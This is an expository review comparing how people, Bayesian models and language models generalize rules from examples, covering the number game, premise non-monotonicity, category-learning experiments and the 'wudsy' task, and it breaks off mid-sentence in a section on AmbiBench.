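Even a modest suspicion that the numbers were chosen because they fit the rule makes the narrower rule the most likely one. But two people with the same priors and the same four examples can still disagree completely about whether 24 fits.

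### A preference for small categories without any sampling

People also seem to favour small categories in tasks that don't involve examples of a rule. Peterson and Griffiths (2017) looked for this preference in ratings of how similar two things are, in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*. If such ratings depend on shared features, and the size principle applies to features too, then a feature's weight should be inversely proportional to the number of things that have it. Sharing trunks should therefore make two animals seem more alike than sharing legs does, because fewer animals have trunks.

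Peterson and Griffiths estimated these weights from 15 sets of word ratings in one database, 17 sets from other sources, and five sets of 120 photographs, whose features came from an image-recognition network. The correlation between a feature's weight and how many things had it averaged −0.43, −0.63 and −0.42 in the three groups, and was negative in 36 of the 37 sets. The −0.63 is less impressive than it looks. In the set of fish, for example, the correlation is −1, but the analysis used only two features, and a straight line always fits two points.

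The pattern is broad, but it may have little to do with sampling. Peterson and Griffiths describe a derivation by Navarro and Perfors (2010) that reaches the same inverse relationship without random draws, assuming only that people look for features that group together closely similar things. Strong sampling is therefore only one possible explanation for a preference for small categories. The ratings also can't show whether the preference grows with each further example, which is the part of the size principle that mattered in the Dalmatian case.

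### When more bears make a weaker argument

People are less convinced that all animals have a property when they hear that polar bears, brown bears and grizzly bears have it than when they hear only that brown bears do, according to *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025). Psychologists call this effect *premise non-monotonicity*, meaning that an added premise, or piece of evidence, can weaken an argument without contradicting its conclusion.

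A learner who assumes weak sampling would never judge the argument this way. The hypothesis that all animals have the property fits any animal that comes up, so a further example can rule out other hypotheses but can't count against this one. Under strong sampling, three bears in a row would be a suspicious coincidence if all animals had the property, so the hypothesis that only bears have it gains support. Padmanabhan and colleagues note that Ransom and colleagues (2016) used the strong-sampling calculation to model how people extend properties from one category to another.

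In *Bayesian Models of Inductive Generalization*, Sanjana and Tenenbaum tested a simpler version on 24 people, who imagined they were training as vets. Participants learned which animals had caught a new disease and judged how likely horses were to catch it. The story made clear that each case was a different animal. People judged horses less likely to catch the disease after learning of three sick chimps than after learning of one. The effect was small, but it went in the same direction for cows, mice, dolphins and elephants.

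The experiment used ten kinds of mammal. Suppose a learner starts with two equally likely possibilities, that the disease affects only chimps and gorillas or that it affects all ten kinds. After the learner sees one chimp with the disease, the smaller group is 5 times as likely as the larger one, and after three chimps it is 125 times as likely. The probability that the disease affects horses therefore falls from 17% after one chimp to less than 1% after three. Sanjana and Tenenbaum's full model includes many more possibilities, including diseases that affect two or three unrelated groups. A rival model, which uses the similarity between horses and the most similar example, predicts no change between one chimp and three, because each chimp is equally similar to a horse.

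Han and colleagues (2024) compared people with GPT models on arguments of this kind. According to Padmanabhan and colleagues, the models had trouble reproducing the bear effect when the prompt contained only the task instructions. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the comparison is now mostly of historical interest. Padmanabhan and colleagues' own experiments, on sets of numbers and cities, also found no strong sign of the suspicious-coincidence effect when five models received only the question.

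This is not necessarily a reasoning error, because the bear argument doesn't include the reason for choosing those three animals. If a zoologist tested whichever animals were nearby, and they happened to be bears, the extra bears are no reason to doubt that the property is general. The usual human answer makes sense if the bears are a random sample of the animals that have the property, or if the speaker mentioned them to make a point.

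### Examples that someone picked on purpose

*Learning from others*, by Shafto, Goodman and Frank, emphasizes that much of the evidence people learn from comes from other people's actions. A good teacher chooses examples deliberately, rather than at random from those that fit the rule. In the model of teaching that Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) use, a teacher picks examples likely to increase the learner's belief in the correct rule.

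A learner who expects this can infer more from each example. Suppose a teacher has in mind either "even numbers" or "powers of two", and can show either 16 or 6. A teacher who means "powers of two" has to show 16. One who means "even numbers" and chooses at random shows 16 half the time, so seeing 16 favours "powers of two" by 2 to 1. A learner who initially thought the two rules equally likely would give "even numbers" a probability of one-third after seeing 16, and would be certain of it after seeing 6. If the teacher instead chooses between the numbers in proportion to these probabilities, 16 comes up only a quarter of the time, so seeing it favours "powers of two" by 4 to 1.

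This kind of inference can also lead a learner to expect too little. Bonawitz and colleagues showed children a toy with several functions. According to Lewis and Frank, children discovered fewer of the other functions when a knowledgeable adult had demonstrated one on purpose than when the adult had seemed to trigger it by accident. The children apparently assumed that a teacher would have shown them anything else worth knowing.

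In an experiment, the researcher picks the examples, and Lewis and Frank warn that participants may interpret any material in light of what they think the researcher intends. This makes human answers harder to use as a baseline. If people and a language model generalize differently from the same examples, the difference may reflect different preferences among rules, or only different assumptions about how the examples were chosen.

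A prompt often doesn't show how its examples were chosen. Suppose a user wants a model to flag urgent emails and gives it three examples, all complaints about billing. If the user simply labelled the first emails of the morning, the sampling is weak, and the examples don't favour "urgent means billing" over a broader rule. If the user searched through a year of mail for the clearest illustrations, the fact that all three concern billing favours the narrower rule. The prompt could be identical in both cases. The user can remove some of the doubt by explaining how they chose the examples, or by adding an urgent email about a server failure, which rules out "billing only" under either assumption.

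## How language models play the number game

In the number game, the prompt at least identifies the source of the examples as a computer program. Researchers have tested language models on the game since 2023. Some models erred by accepting almost any number, others by accepting little beyond the examples. Most of these models are obsolete as of late 2026, and there are still few results for newer ones.

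### Rules in words, weighed by Bayes' rule

In 2023, Ellis tried GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, on the sets that Tenenbaum had shown to eight people. Ellis gave GPT-4 the examples and a test number, measured the probability that it would answer "yes", and rescaled these probabilities to fit the human ratings. Even after this rescaling, GPT-4's judgments were "decidedly different from humans".

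Ellis's hybrid, which uses a language model to propose rules and Bayes' rule to weigh them, came much closer. The language model, OpenAI's Codex, was trained on computer code. It wrote the rules in English, then translated each one into Python. Running the code on the numbers from 1 to 100 showed which numbers each rule covered.

The system matched people's judgments closely partly because its prior was learned from their ratings. The fit was only decent with a simpler prior, which was the probability a small language model assigned to each rule's wording. The fit was poor when the system proposed rules without using the examples, because there are far too many possible rules to find a good one by chance. The fit also got worse when the rules were written in Python instead of English, so how easily a rule can be put into words may be a fair guide to how natural people find it.

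The comparison with GPT-4 wasn't quite even, since the best version of the hybrid learned its prior from human ratings, while GPT-4's answers were only rescaled. Still, Codex could produce sensible rules when prompted for a description, but a yes-or-no prompt doesn't require a model to come up with any rule.

### Five models and three prompts

In April 2025, Padmanabhan and colleagues tested whether that matters. They used GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and three small open models: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They took the 146 sets from Bigelow and Piantadosi's human data that fit at least two of Tenenbaum's 33 mathematical rules, leaving out intervals. For each set, the models gave yes-or-no answers to test numbers, and the participants' majority vote was used as the human answer.

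To find out which rule a set of answers resembled most, the researchers computed an F1 score for each rule that fitted the examples. F1 combines the share of accepted numbers that belong to the rule with the share of the rule's numbers that were accepted, and it is high only if both are high. A model that accepts all 100 numbers scores 0.67 for "even numbers" but only 0.13 for "powers of two". The researchers counted a model as preferring the narrowest rule if that rule had the highest score. By the size principle, that preference should grow as the examples accumulate.

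People's preference for the narrowest rule grew with more examples, though not as strongly as the Bayesian model's. When the language models received only the question, in most cases their answers matched the narrowest rule no better than random answers or answering yes to everything. GPT-4o improved slightly with three or four examples. But after seeing 93, 43, 83 and 53, for instance, people strongly favoured "numbers ending in 3" over "odd numbers", and GPT-4o didn't.

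Padmanabhan and colleagues then tried two longer prompts. One began with two worked examples of the game, each with a reason for the answer ("Yes, because the program seems to be producing integers that are divisible by 3"). The other, called the Knowledge prompt, listed the properties of every number involved. The table shows how often each model answered yes. People answered yes for 24% of the numbers. The Bayesian model did so for 12%, counting a probability of at least 50% as a yes.

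| Model | Question only | With worked examples | With properties listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 | 4% | 38% | 7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42% | 12% | 68% |
| Llama-3-8B | 85% | 59% | 23% |
| Mistral-7B | 52% | 78% | 79% |

With the properties listed, GPT-4o behaved much like people. Its answers increasingly favored the narrowest rule as the examples accumulated, and it answered yes about as often as people did. Llama-3-8B also answered yes about as often as people, but its answers followed the narrowest rule much less well, so a similar rate of yes answers doesn't show that a model accepts the same numbers as people.

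Padmanabhan and colleagues write that the models mostly said yes when given only the question. The table shows this for just two of the five models, and GPT-3.5 mostly said no. The scoring could easily hide that problem. A model that accepts only the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64 gets an F1 score of 0.73 for "powers of two" and 0.15 for "even numbers", so it counts as preferring the narrowest rule, although it hasn't generalized at all. This may have happened with GPT-3.5. When the properties were listed, it counted as preferring the narrowest rule in most sets, but it accepted only 7% of the numbers and its F1 scores barely rose.

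### Missing facts or missing rules

Suppose the examples are 64 and 96, and the question is whether the program will also produce 49. The Knowledge prompt first lists the properties of each number. It lists 64 as an even number ending in 4, a square, a cube, a multiple of 4 and 8, and a power of 2, 4 and 8. It lists 96 as an even number ending in 6 and a multiple of 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12. It lists 49 as an odd number ending in 9, a square, a multiple of 7 and a power of 7. The three rules that fit both examples (even, divisible by 4, divisible by 8) are easy to find because they appear in the lists for both 64 and 96. None of them appears in the list for 49.

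This could help a model that doesn't know that 96 is divisible by 8, or one that knows but wouldn't otherwise have used the fact. To distinguish these cases, Padmanabhan and colleagues asked the models directly about single numbers, with questions such as "Is 2 an even number?" GPT-4o had an average F1 of 0.98, so it had hardly any facts to gain from the lists. It seems to have lacked a set of candidate rules to choose from.

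Of the two prompts, the worked examples are probably the better evidence for this. They moved GPT-4o towards the narrowest rule about as well as the lists did, even though they contain no facts about 64 or 96.

 They do show the model what kind of rule to look for, though, so they aren't a neutral nudge.

Missing facts did hold back the smaller models. Llama-3-8B scored 0.47 and Mistral-7B 0.38 on the same questions about numbers. But both models narrowed their answers only weakly even after the lists supplied those facts, so they apparently had trouble using the rules as well as finding them.

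GPT-4o accepted too many numbers to have been using the lists in a cruder way, accepting a number only if it has every property the examples share. After 64 alone, that method would accept no other number. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, the shared properties are "even" and "power of two", so it would accept every power of two except 1. Its answers would come to match the narrowest rule without any weighing of coincidences. But a number with every shared property fits all the candidate rules, so the Bayesian model would accept it too. The cruder method can therefore never accept more than the Bayesian model's 12%, and GPT-4o accepted 25%.

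Padmanabhan and colleagues repeated the test with cities, since models may know more about cities than about divisibility. They chose 500 cities that appear often on the web and 18 rules, such as "in Europe", "capital cities" and "cities with an NFL team". Frankfurt and Marseille, for example, are in Europe, in the northern hemisphere and in developed countries, and "in Europe" is the narrowest of these rules. Most of the 181 example sets grew one city at a time, which makes the effect of each added city easier to see than in the number data.

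All five models scored at least 0.81 on questions about single cities, but when given only the game's question, they again showed no clear preference for the narrowest rule. GPT-4o accepted 85% of the cities with the question alone, 30% with the properties listed, and 21% with worked examples. The Bayesian model accepted 23%. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, which had narrowed their answers little on numbers, narrowed them substantially on cities when given the lists. Nobody has collected human answers for this version, so the models can be compared only with an ideal learner.

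### A model that stayed with the example

In December 2025, Bazigaran and Sohn reported a different problem in o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. For each of the 255 sets in the human data, they asked the model about every number from 1 to 100, ten times each. This let them compare the model's share of yes answers with the share of people who said yes.

After a single example, such as 15, 10 or 43, o1-mini accepted that number and almost nothing else. People also accepted some nearby numbers and some that fitted a rule, such as other multiples of five. After 10 and 3, people were gradually less likely to accept numbers farther from the examples, a pattern largely missing from o1-mini's answers. When the examples were far apart, as with 70 and 15, both people and o1-mini found a mathematical rule. With four examples, o1-mini's answers were about as close to the Bayesian model's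 as people's were.

Bazigaran and Sohn measured these differences with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical patterns and 1 for patterns with no overlap. The usual calculation scales each learner's yes rates to add up to 1 across all the numbers, giving patterns P and Q. It then measures how far each is from their average, M:

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

If one learner accepts only 16 and another accepts all seven powers of two, for example, the divergence is 0.69.

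They also changed the Bayesian model one part at a time to see which version best matched each learner. The table gives the average divergence, so lower values mean a closer match.

| Version of the Bayesian model | People | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, original settings | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Full model, best-fitting settings | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Without the size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Only the rule with the highest posterior | 0.60 | 0.50 |
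| Only the rule with the highest likelihood | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The fitted share of prior weight on mathematical rules, as opposed to intervals, was 0.9 for people and 1 for o1-mini, which suggests that o1-mini relied on mathematical rules and ignored how close numbers were to each other. The gap is small, and the figure for people may be high because Bigelow and Piantadosi generated their sets from mathematical functions, which gave participants little reason to think of intervals.

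The last row of the table describes o1-mini best. This version ignores the prior and applies whichever fitting rule makes the examples most probable, which is always the narrowest one. The list of rules includes intervals that contain a single number, so after 43 this version accepts only 43, as o1-mini did. Bazigaran and Sohn conclude that o1-mini follows a maximum-likelihood strategy, but the fit doesn't show that it compares likelihoods, because a model that just repeats a lone example would fit equally well.

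### Do people follow the size principle?

In the same table, dropping the size principle brought the Bayesian model slightly closer to human answers, reducing the distance from 0.36 to 0.33, which is awkward for the Bayesian account of people. But in Tenenbaum's original study, dropping the principle made the fit much worse, and Padmanabhan and colleagues found that people increasingly prefer the narrowest rule as they see more examples.

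Much of the conflict could come from the scoring. Suppose that after seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, 60% of people accept only powers of two and 40% accept every even number. A majority vote then gives the powers of two, so people appear to follow the size principle perfectly. But the yes rate for 24 is 40%. For a learner who starts with equal odds on the two rules, the size principle predicts a rate of about 0.04%, and a model without it predicts 50%. The second prediction is much closer, even though most people chose the narrower rule.

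People probably favour narrower rules, but less strongly than the formula predicts. This would also fit Lake and colleagues' finding that many people who see 66 and 78 choose "even numbers" over "multiples of six". The best fit to people in the table, 0.30, comes from a model that keeps the size principle but allows for some random answers. Bazigaran and Sohn didn't make the same adjustments to the version without the size principle, so their figures don't show whether people use a weak form of it or none at all.

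### Too broad and too narrow

The two studies appear to conflict, one finding that language models generalize too broadly and the other too narrowly, mostly because they tested different models. Padmanabhan and colleagues asked different models the same plain question and got yes rates from 4% to 85%. Bazigaran and Sohn also tried a few models besides o1-mini and found both errors. DeepSeek-V3 hardly went beyond the examples, while Llama-3-8B often accepted nearly every number when they turned off the randomness in its answers. Llama-3-8B also generalized too broadly in Padmanabhan and colleagues' study.

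The prompt matters about as much. Gemma-2-9B accepted 12% of numbers when the prompt gave worked examples and 68% when it listed the properties, while GPT-3.5's acceptance rate rose from 4% to 38% when it got worked examples. Results from a single prompt are therefore weak evidence of a model's preferences.

Asking yes-or-no questions may also make o1-mini look narrower than it is. In the interactive version of Tenenbaum's model, the probability that 32 fits the rule is 0.34 when 16 is the only example. A learner who agrees with that figure and always gives the likelier answer will reject 32 in all ten runs. People have different hunches, so some of them say yes and their combined answers look graded. Ten runs of one model are therefore a poor match for ten people. The question format can't fully explain o1-mini's narrow answers, though, because the same learner would accept 64, which has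 a probability of 0.74.

The same problem affects the finding that people average over many rules while o1-mini uses only one. If each person picked a single rule and different people picked different ones, the group's answers would still look like averaging.

### Newer models

One way around this is to ask a model to predict how a group of people would answer. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) does this with 20 datasets, including 500 questions from the number game. A score of 0 means the model does no better than predicting an even split between the answers, and 100 means a perfect prediction. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 overall, and slightly lower, 39.5, when it reasoned at length before answering.

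Hu and colleagues also compared models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Instruction tuning improved predictions by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed, but made them worse where people were most divided. People are often divided after seeing a single number, so instruction tuning could make models' predictions overconfident in those cases. But the result is for all 20 datasets combined, and the number game may not follow the overall pattern.

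The most recent test, *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, September 2026), converted 258 psychology experiments, including the number game, into a common format and gave them to 50 models. Each model got the same instructions as the participants and answered every question ten times. On the text-only experiments, the answers of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, explained 59% of the variation in people's average answers. By comparison, answers from half of the participants explained about 93% of the variation in answers from the other half, after a correction for the smaller groups.

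Newer models weren't always closer to people. GPT-5.2 explained 51% and the much older GPT-4o 52%. Repeated answers from one model also varied less than answers from different people, consistent with the o1-mini results. GPT-5.2 showed 72% of the human variation, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38% and Claude Opus 10%. When the researchers instead asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict the spread of human answers, it came much closer to the real spread. So a model can predict people's answers fairly well and still answer differently itself.

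Wu and colleagues give no overall score for the number game, but they describe one case in detail, in which the program has produced 15, 39 and 35 and the question is whether it will also produce 41. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 answered yes in every run, on the grounds that all the numbers are odd. Only 18% of people agreed. Wu and colleagues suggest that people hedge between "odd numbers" and "numbers in the teens and thirties", while the models commit to the first compact rule that fits.

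They picked this case because the mismatch was large, so it isn't typical. Only eleven people answered, and two of them said yes, so the true share could be as high as about half. On this question, the three language models gave a different answer from most people, but so does the Bayesian model, which represents an ideal learner. If every interval is equally plausible beforehand, it gives 41 a probability of about 88%, because 41 is odd and only two above 39.

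## Which rules people and models prefer when several fit

When people and language models see 15, 39 and 35 and disagree about whether 41 fits the same rule, they may have started with different priors. Researchers can estimate priors only indirectly, from the rules learners pick up quickly, their early mistakes, and their answers when two rules fit equally well. Such experiments suggest that learners prefer rules with short descriptions and rules about features they notice easily.

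### Six ways to sort eight objects

In 1961 the psychologists Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins studied how people learn categories of objects with three features, each with two values. An object might be square or triangular, black or white, and large or small, which makes eight possible objects. There are 70 ways to put four of them in a category and leave four out. These reduce to six types, because categories such as "all the squares" and "all the large objects" pose the same kind of problem.

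The table gives one category of each type, and the number of objects a learner could sort correctly with the best rule about a single feature. The last column shows the error rates predicted by a model that Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues set out in *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (2008). (This is Noah Goodman, not the Nelson Goodman of "grue".)

| Type | Objects in the category | Correct out of 8 with one feature | Model's error rate |
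|---|---|---|---|
| I | Squares | 8 | 0% |
| II | Black squares and white triangles | 4 | 17% |
| III | Large squares and small black objects | 6 | 24% |
| IV | Objects with at least two of: square, black, large | 6 | 24% |
| V | Squares, but with the small white triangle in place of the small white square | 6 | 25% |
| VI | The large black square, and the three objects that differ from it in exactly two features | 4 | 48% |

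People find type I easiest to learn and type VI hardest, with types III, IV and V about equally hard in between. The position of type II is less certain. Goodman and colleagues rank it between type I and the middle group, while *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* ranks it level with that group.

This order suggests that people find some rules more natural than others. The size principle can't explain it, because every category covers four objects. Ambiguity can't either, because a learner who has seen all eight objects with their labels has nothing left to infer.

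Type II shows that resemblance alone doesn't explain this. Changing one feature of any object in the table's type II category puts it outside the category in two cases out of three, so a learner who goes by overall resemblance will often be wrong. For types III and IV, this happens in only half the cases. Rhesus monkeys find type II harder than types III to V, according to Goodman and colleagues, and so do people when the features are hard to perceive separately. When the features are easy to perceive separately, people seem to discover the two-feature rule.

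The human baseline also depends on who takes part. Lake and colleagues used data from 48 adults aged 18 to 21 and 48 aged 60 to 87, who learned types I to IV. The younger group answered 79% of the questions correctly and the older group 66%. As with the number game, Lake and colleagues trained a network to copy a Bayesian model, here Goodman and colleagues' model, and then tuned it on people's answers. After the first of six rounds of learning, 2% of the rules that best described the untuned network used only one feature. Tuning raised that share to 17% for the younger group and 5% for the older one. Both groups therefore favoured the simplest rules more than the Bayesian model does, although it already favours them.

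### Scoring a rule by its length

The model's preference for simple rules comes from a grammar, a set of instructions for generating rules at random. Each rule is a list of alternatives joined by "or", and each alternative is a list of conditions joined by "and". A condition names one feature and one value. After each alternative or condition, a random choice determines whether to add another or end the list. Long rules are improbable because more random choices have to turn out a particular way.

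Suppose the objects have a fourth feature, a border that is either present or absent. The prior for the rule "squares" then has four factors.

- The writer adds one alternative and stops. If the chance of adding is *p*, this has probability *p*(1 − *p*). The model doesn't fix *p*, so it averages over every value from 0 to 1, which gives 1/6.
- The writer adds one condition to that alternative and stops, which also has probability 1/6.
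- The writer picks shape from the four features, with probability 1/4.
- The writer picks "square" rather than "triangle", with probability 1/2.

P(squares) = 1/6 × 1/6 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/288 ≈ 0.0035

The paper gives the prior as 0.0017, but its factors multiply to 1/288. The same method assigns "large squares, or black objects without a border" a prior of about 0.00000006, so "squares" starts out about 58,800 times as plausible.

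The longer rule can still be more probable if it fits the examples better. Goodman and colleagues apply the model to an experiment by Medin and Schaffer (1978), in which people learned to sort nine objects with four features. In the terms used here, "squares" sorts seven of the nine correctly and the longer rule sorts all nine. Tenenbaum's number-game model would eliminate "squares" at the first misfit. Goodman and colleagues' model allows a small chance that any example is an exception to be ignored, so each misfit multiplies a rule's likelihood by e⁻ᵇ, where *b* measures how reluctant the learner is to accept exceptions.

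If *b* is 1, two misfits reduce the odds in favor of "squares" by a factor of about 7, and it still leads the longer rule by roughly 8,000 to 1. If *b* is 6, they reduce the odds by a factor of about 163,000, and the longer rule leads by nearly 3 to 1. In the model, seeing the same examples six times has the same effect as raising *b* from 1 to 6. A learner should therefore start with a short rule that has exceptions and move to a longer one as the exceptions recur. McKinley and Nosofsky (1993) observed such a shift in people, who relied at first on two features that were each right most of the time, and later on a more complicated combination that was always right.

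With only *b* adjusted, the model accounts for 98% of the variation in people's average judgments in Medin and Schaffer's task. An older model that builds rules and lists exceptions to them does equally well, but its full form has nine adjustable numbers.

As in the number game, a close match to people's average answers doesn't show what any one person is doing. Goodman and colleagues suspect that each person settles on one rule or a few, and that these differ from person to person. They cite a finding by Lamberts (2000) that one person's answers vary much less over many rounds than the group average would suggest. If they are right, a language model that gives the same answer ten times in a row may be more like a single person than it seems.

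The length of a rule also depends on the vocabulary used to state it. "Black squares and white triangles" takes four conditions in this grammar. In a language with a basic word for "if and only if", it takes two, because the rule becomes "square if and only if black". Nelson Goodman's riddle therefore applies here as well, since "grue" is a short word to anyone who treats it as basic. We can use a preference for short rules to predict what a learner will infer only if we know which ideas the learner treats as basic.

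### Learning what "wudsy" means

In the experiments with eight objects, earlier objects disappear from view, so long rules may be hard partly because people forget the examples. In the "wudsy" experiment, Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016) kept all the earlier examples on the screen. Participants judged 25 sets of one to five shapes, about 75 shapes in all. The shapes came in three sizes, three colours and three forms. The same hidden rule applied to every set, and participants saw the correct answers after each one.

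The full experiment had 112 rules. Of these, 34 are *propositional*, meaning that a learner can judge each shape on its own, as with "blue or small". The other 78 are *first-order* rules, which depend on the rest of the set, such as "the only blue shape" or "the same colour as another shape".

With 27 kinds of shape, there are 2²⁷, or about 134 million, ways to decide which kinds are wudsy if each shape is judged on its own. If the first set contains three different shapes, about 17 million remain after it. After 75 random shapes, the learner has yet to see only one or two kinds on average, so just a few possibilities remain. A learner's preferences therefore matter most in the early sets. By the end, the score on propositional rules mainly measures whether the learner found the rule and applied it correctly.

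In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) gave the task to ten language models, describing each shape in words ("medium blue rectangle"). The table shows the share of correct labels for some of these models, over the whole task and over the last quarter of the shapes. Always answering "no" would score about 56% across the whole experiment.

| Learner | Propositional, all | Propositional, last quarter | First-order, all | First-order, last quarter |
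|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 93% | 74% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 91% | 99% | 70% | 74% |
| Gemma-7B | 89% | 97% | 76% | 78% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 88% | 95% | 72% | 75% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 86% | 65% | 70% |

These models date from 2023 and early 2024, so their scores are of little use for judging what current models can do. But the scores do show that general training on text was already enough for a model to match an average person on this task. GPT-4 did better than people on propositional rules and worse on first-order ones. It fell in the bottom quarter of human scores on 17% of the rules, about as often as a randomly chosen participant did.

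Gemma-7B, a small open model from Google, had an advantage that the table doesn't show. It labelled one shape at a time and saw the correct answers for earlier shapes in the same set, while people and GPT-4 had to label the whole set before getting any feedback. Those answers could help a lot with a rule like "the only blue shape", because once one shape in a set has turned out to be wudsy, the others can't be.

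### The rules GPT-4 gave

Loo and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to state its rule before labelling each new set. On the propositional tasks, the stated rules predicted 96% of its labels. But by the last set, GPT-4 had stated the true rule, or an equivalent one, in 15 of the 34 tasks (44%). The Bayesian model's top-ranked rule was right in 28 of them (82%).

Ambiguity doesn't explain the other 19 rules. Loo and colleagues counted a rule as a match if it gave the correct label for every shape seen so far, so each of the 19 contradicted at least one example. When the correct rule was "blue and a circle", GPT-4 proposed "large and blue", which fitted 85% of the labels. When it was "blue or small", GPT-4 proposed small triangles and small rectangles, which fitted 70%. GPT-4 also failed all three tasks that involved "one or the other but not both", whereas the Bayesian model solved them with its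 built-in "if and only if".

On first-order rules, GPT-4 never stated the true rule at the end of a task, while the Bayesian model did so in 23% of tasks. GPT-4 seldom mentioned the other shapes in the set, although the prompt said they might matter. When the true rule was "one of the smallest", it gave a list of sizes and forms that fitted only 35% of the labels.

Loo and colleagues take the 96% as a sign that the labels and the stated rule come from the same internal representation. But GPT-4 wrote the rule first, so a simpler explanation may be that it followed what it had written. Asking for a rule also seems to have changed its answers, since its score in the last quarter fell from 99% to 93% on propositional rules and from 74% to 69% on first-order ones. The stated rules may therefore be a poor guide to how GPT-4 labelled shapes when it wasn't asked for a rule.

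GPT-4's rules were also wordy. When the true rule was "small and blue", it listed small blue circles, rectangles and triangles. Both descriptions pick out the same shapes, but Goodman and colleagues' grammar would assign the list a much lower probability. Loo and colleagues suggest that people may also add pieces to a rule as new examples arrive, and may not strongly prefer short rules. They couldn't check this because the descriptions from Piantadosi's participants were too vague to compare.

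People's labels, however, suggest that they don't build long lists. When Lake and colleagues tuned a network on the wudsy data, the rules that best described its answers became an average of 2.2 operations shorter. This analysis could only use rules from the original Bayesian model, so it might miss some of the ways people patch a rule together. But it draws on people's own answers, whereas the evidence for long lists comes from what GPT-4 wrote.

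### Two results for GPT-4

When Ellis gave GPT-4 the same task in 2023, it scored much lower than people. Ellis's hybrid, this time with GPT-4 proposing the rules, came within 3% of human accuracy. Ellis concluded that a language model alone is not an effective way to infer rules. A year or so later, Loo and colleagues found that GPT-4 did about as well as people.

The prompts differed in several ways. Ellis grouped the shapes under headings for positive and negative examples and gave examples of possible rules. Loo and colleagues wrote the label next to each shape, left out the example rules, and presented the earlier labels as if they were GPT-4's own replies. They didn't test these changes separately, so it isn't clear which of them mattered, if any did.

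OpenAI may also have changed the model in the meantime. In March 2025, Loo and colleagues couldn't reproduce their April 2024 result with nominally the same version of GPT-4. Its score on the last quarter of first-order shapes dropped from 74% to 69%, while its score on propositional rules stayed at 99%. They attributed the drop to changes at OpenAI. But the new prompt could account for all of it, because it asked for a rule before the labels, and the same request had already lowered the score to 69% in 2024.

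### Making the same mistakes along the way

A total score doesn't show where in the sequence a learner made mistakes. In the wudsy task, people's accuracy often falls sharply at a particular set and then recovers. Piantadosi and colleagues interpreted such a fall as a sign that a new example had contradicted the rule most people favoured until then. If a model's accuracy falls at the same set, the model was probably favouring a similar wrong rule.

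For each shape, Loo and colleagues compared the probability that a model gave to "wudsy" with the share of people who chose it. Without further training, Gemma-7B and the March 2025 version of GPT-4 each explained roughly half of the variation in people's answers. Loo and colleagues then tuned Gemma-7B on the answers of one group of participants and tested it on another group, who had learned the same rules from different shapes. The tuned model explained 85% of the variation, more than the best Bayesian model, and did poorly in many of the same places as people. Ellis's hybrid had reached 81%, but only on the first 15 sets.

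Loo and colleagues describe the comparison as fair because researchers had also fitted the Bayesian models to people's answers. The comparison isn't quite even, since tuning adjusted about 2% of Gemma-7B's weights, more than a hundred million numbers. A model with that many adjustable weights might memorize how people respond to each rule. To check for this, Loo and colleagues tuned another copy on 92 of the 112 rules and tested it on the other 20. It fitted people's answers to those 20 about as well as the copy tuned on all 112.

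But the 20 rules used the same building blocks as the other 92, so tuning on "circle or blue, but not both" gives a model some help with "circle or not blue, but not both". Ellis had invented two rules with a new building block: shapes of the most common colour in the set, and shapes of the least common colour. People learned both within a few sets, but the tuned Gemma-7B did no better on them than the untuned one. Tuning had apparently changed how strongly the model favoured some ideas it already used, bringing it closer to people, without giving it a general human-like sense of which rules are natural.

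The tuned model also missed some rules that people found easy. For the rule "the same colour as another shape", people reached high accuracy by the end, while the model stayed near chance.

### Features that stand out

In the experiments that Goodman and colleagues modelled, the researchers cancelled out differences between features. If half the participants sorted by length, the other half sorted by angle. This isolates the effect of a rule's logical form, but it also removes a large part of what guides people's choice of rule elsewhere. In the number game, for example, "divisible by two" is about as long as "divisible by six", but people who see 66 and 78 notice "divisible by two" much more easily.

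Psychologists call this quality *salience*. Researchers can study it with AmbiBench, the test in which Tamkin and colleagues had people and models label sentences X or Y. AmbiBench uses three pairs of features.

| Sentence | One feature | The other feature |
|---|---|---|
| The bear is in the meadow | Animal or human | Outdoors or indoors |
| She is in the museum with the rabbi | Religious or secular leader | "She" or "he" |
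| Paul Atreides may not be in the film studio | Proper or common noun | Negated or not |

In the first experiment, from 2022, a person or model saw two labelled sentences whose labels could be explained by either of two features, then a third sentence for which the features implied different labels. The instruction either named the feature that mattered or replaced it with "[category withheld]". When the instruction named the feature, people were perfect on five of the six features. The two best models, versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on human feedback, did nearly as well. The other models did poorly, including a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion weights but no such training.

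When the instruction didn't name the feature, nothing in the prompt showed which feature was intended, and people scored 100% on negation. If negation's salience explains that score, they should have scored close to 0% when the proper noun was the intended feature. Tamkin and colleagues mention no scores that low, only scores of about 50%.

Each score also comes from only five to nine people, because the 51 participants in one version of the experiment and the 33 in the other were split across six features. Eight people guessing by coin toss would all be right about once in 256 attempts, and this could have happened on any of the six features. Negation may well stand out to people, but this result is weak evidence that it does.

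### Twenty examples

A second experiment withheld the feature but gave twenty examples. Participants labelled each sentence, saw the right answer and went on to the next. There were 96 people, 16 for each feature. Both features varied at random, so each sentence after the first had an even chance of separating them. The chance that they are still tied after *n* examples is

(1/2)ⁿ⁻¹

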